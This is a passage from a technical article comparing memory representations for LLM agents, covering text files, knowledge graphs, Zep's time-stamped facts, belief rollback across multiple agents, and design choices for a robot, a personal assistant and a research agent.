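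The text files also had faults. In one case the agent kept a separate file for each neighbour. When the user moved to Montreal, it updated the user's file but left "neighbour" in the files of people in Bali. A hint about how to organise the notes prevented this. Hints generally raised scores, but errors remained, especially in the accounts, where the agent skipped some payments, counted others twice and invented a few. Even an agent that recorded each message correctly 99.5% of the time would have only about a 29% chance of recording 250 messages without a mistake (0.995²⁵⁰).

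Each type of task had only 10 to 15 problems, and most of the memory systems in the table were run only once, so small differences mean little. The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of memory. With the same text files, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 50% and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 27%. Shutova and colleagues, who work at Yandex and Russian universities, did not enter a memory system of their own.

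The two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, because LongMemEval mostly tests whether a system can find the right conversation, while the other benchmark tests whether it can combine hundreds of messages. *On the Structural Memory of LLM Agents* (Zeng, Fang and colleagues, 2024) had already found that text chunks, triples, single facts and summaries each suited different tasks, and that mixtures of them handled noise best.

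In their September 2026 survey, *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues conclude that graph structure does not automatically improve retrieval. They cite Hu and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation. More usefully, they observe that most benchmarks check only the final answer, not whether the graph is correct. A robot could therefore pass a test by reaching the right ward even if its graph was wrong about all the other doors.

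### Starting with less

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (August 2026) argues that builders should add a vector index or a graph only after measuring retrieval failures that call for one. Jarmak describes a review of a new agent whose design included both before anyone had asked it a question. Jarmak recommends starting with text search and an ordinary relational database that stores events with their times and sources.

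A specific failure then justifies each addition. If a porter asks about "the blocked way into Maternity" and the log contains "door 3 is jammed", text search finds no shared words, and a vector index may help. If people keep asking which wards depend on a lift whose maintenance firm has changed, the robot has to follow several relations to answer, and a graph may help. But a program that extracts the graph can merge two lifts into one or give a relation the wrong dates, and the robot will then reach a false answer even though its path through the graph is valid.

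Jarmak suggests writing a set of test questions before comparing any stores. The set should include exact lookups, paraphrases, questions about particular times and checks that deleted facts no longer appear. Because the original events stay in the database, the builder can add an index later or replace it with a better one.

The evidence for this advice is thin. Jarmak calls it "directional, practitioner-weighted, and contested", and none of the three studies behind it is graded as strong in the book. It is still sensible, because anyone who starts with the event log can add a graph later, and keeping only an extracted graph permanently loses whatever the extraction left out. Hu and colleagues' results also support it, since their graph worked best when the model used it to find the full conversations.

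### A graph with two clocks

Many systems combine the forms. Nguyen and colleagues describe two examples: LiCoMemory, which uses a small graph to index summaries and original dialogue, and H-Mem, which pairs a graph of people and things with a tree of events and summaries. Zep, a commercial memory service, is the best-known hybrid. Preston Rasmussen and colleagues at the company described it in January 2025.

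Zep stores the original messages and uses a language model to extract entities and the relations between them. It finds candidates by vector similarity, by keywords and by following links, then ranks them again. What distinguishes it most is how it handles time. Each relation can have one pair of dates for when it was true and another for when the system accepted it. Suppose a porter locks door 3 at 09:00 and the robot hears of it at 09:30:

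| Fact | True from | True until | Accepted at | Replaced at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door 3 is unlocked | 07:10 | 09:00 | 07:12 | 09:30 |
| Door 3 is locked | 09:00 | | 09:30 | |

If the robot drove into the locked door at 09:15, an investigator can now establish both that the door was locked at the time and that the robot believed it was unlocked. A store with only one date per fact would not separate what was true from what the robot believed. The dates may still be wrong, because a language model extracting them can misread a phrase such as "since this morning".

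Comparisons of commercial memory systems deserve suspicion. Rasmussen and colleagues reported that Zep raised GPT-4o's score on LongMemEval to 71.2%, from 60.2% with the whole history in the prompt. Later in 2025, the makers of Mem0 tested both products on LoCoMo. They reported about 66% for Zep, about 68% for the graph version of Mem0, and 73% for simply putting the whole conversation in the prompt. Zep's company accused them of configuring Zep badly and claimed a score of 84%, which it corrected to 75%. Mem0 replied with a figure of 58% for Zep.

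HaluMem reports another comparison, which Hu and colleagues reprint. On histories of medium length, Zep answered 55.5% of questions correctly, and Mem0 answered 53.0% without its graph and 54.7% with it. On long histories, Zep fell only to 50.2%, while the two versions of Mem0 fell to 28.1% and 32.4%. This favours Zep for large stores, but HaluMem doesn't report which models each product used to extract its memories.

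### Sharing beliefs between agents

A hospital's twenty robots need to agree on which doors are open. Copying one robot's store to the others is easy if it contains only triples. Agreement is harder to establish if each robot also writes its own notes and plans with a language model, because "Door 3 shut, go by 4" and "Use door 4 today" are different texts that lead to the same route.

*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes that robots copy evidence exactly but beliefs only in substance. Every robot has an identical log of observations and its own graph of beliefs, which links each belief to the log entries and earlier beliefs that support it. When a robot reaches an important conclusion, it sends the others that conclusion with its supporting links and a confidence score. Each recipient requests any supporting beliefs it lacks, then checks the new belief against its own.

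Suppose a faulty sensor reports that door 3 is on fire, and one robot concludes that ward 5 is cut off and tells the rest. If only the sensor reading were corrected, the robots would still avoid the ward. He and Yu's rollback removes the false premise and everything derived from it. If a removed belief also had other support, the language model tries to derive it again from what remains. This is truth maintenance for a group of agents, and it again depends on a correct record of which beliefs support which.

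He and Yu also bound how far two robots' beliefs can drift apart. If each exchange multiplies their difference by at most γ, and new errors add at most δ on average, the expected difference eventually stays below

δ / (1 − γ)

With δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.2 when γ = 0.5 and 2 when γ = 0.95. The result assumes that exchanges bring beliefs closer together, but He and Yu admit that exchanges between language models may instead make a disagreement worse.

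A more practical weakness is that their procedure for detecting contradictions skips any pair of beliefs whose meanings are closer than a set threshold. Builders may measure this closeness with embeddings. "Door 3 is locked" and "Door 3 is unlocked" are likely to have very similar embeddings, so a robot might accept both. A rule that a door has only one lock state would detect the contradiction.

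The experimental evidence is slight. In a simulation by He and Yu, who work at OpenKedge.io, five language models managed 100 cloud services. After a false alarm, agents with uncorrected beliefs made an average of 6.4 further mistakes, compared with 0.15 after a rollback. The researchers ran the simulation only once and call the results illustrative.

### Choosing for three agents

A builder can group an agent's beliefs by what would happen if one were wrong or could not be found, then choose a representation for each group. Here is an example for three agents.

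| Agent | Must be provable | Must be readable | May stay approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | It never sets out for a ward it believes unreachable, and never exceeds its safe speed | Lock states and connections, with their sources and times | Recognising doors in camera images, interpreting porters' messages |
| Personal assistant | It never sends money without approval, and totals match the recorded payments | What it believes about the user, where it learned this and when it was true | Finding old conversations, guessing tastes |
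| Research agent | Every quotation matches its stored source, and spending stays within a limit | Each main claim, the evidence for it and the evidence against it | Finding related papers, suggesting hypotheses |

A few thousand triples and a handful of rules are enough for the robot. They fit in memory, and simple reasoning over them takes negligible compute. Checking every combination of locks in the building would be infeasible, so the builder can model-check the rule for choosing a door on a small example, then use a runtime monitor to enforce it everywhere. A neural network should still process camera images, with the robot converting its output into lock facts that have an expiry time. A vector index would add little because the robot's queries already specify the door. If staff use several names for a ward, a list of those names is easier to check than a table of similarities.

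The personal assistant has to handle years of messages on unpredictable subjects. Its builder can keep the original messages in a database with text search, and add a vector index if searches often fail because the user's questions and the messages use different words. Payments belong in a ledger with fixed columns that a program adds up, because language models did badly when they kept accounts in their own notes. The proof about totals covers only the payments in the ledger, so the ledger should take them from the bank's records instead of from conversation. Beliefs about the user need validity dates, because "lives in Bali" stops being true when the user moves but still explains last year's bookings. The user must also be able to read and correct these beliefs. If the user deletes a message, the assistant must delete or recheck every summary and vector it made from that message.

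The research agent can't have a complete ontology in advance, because part of its work is to find out which concepts matter. Its hypotheses are best written in prose and linked to the exact passages and experimental results behind them. A program can prove that a quotation appears in a stored paper by comparing the characters, but it can't prove that the passage supports the hypothesis. The agent can search by both keywords and vectors, and it should use several queries, because a single query may not find both of the papers that together refute a hypothesis. It should also log searches that found nothing, so that a reader can tell whether no evidence exists or the agent only looked once. When it runs the same kind of experiment hundreds of times, the results have a fixed structure and belong in a table. If a dataset turns out to be faulty, the agent can follow its links to the claims that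 used it. The agent will have failed to record some links, so a person should also search the prose for the dataset's name.
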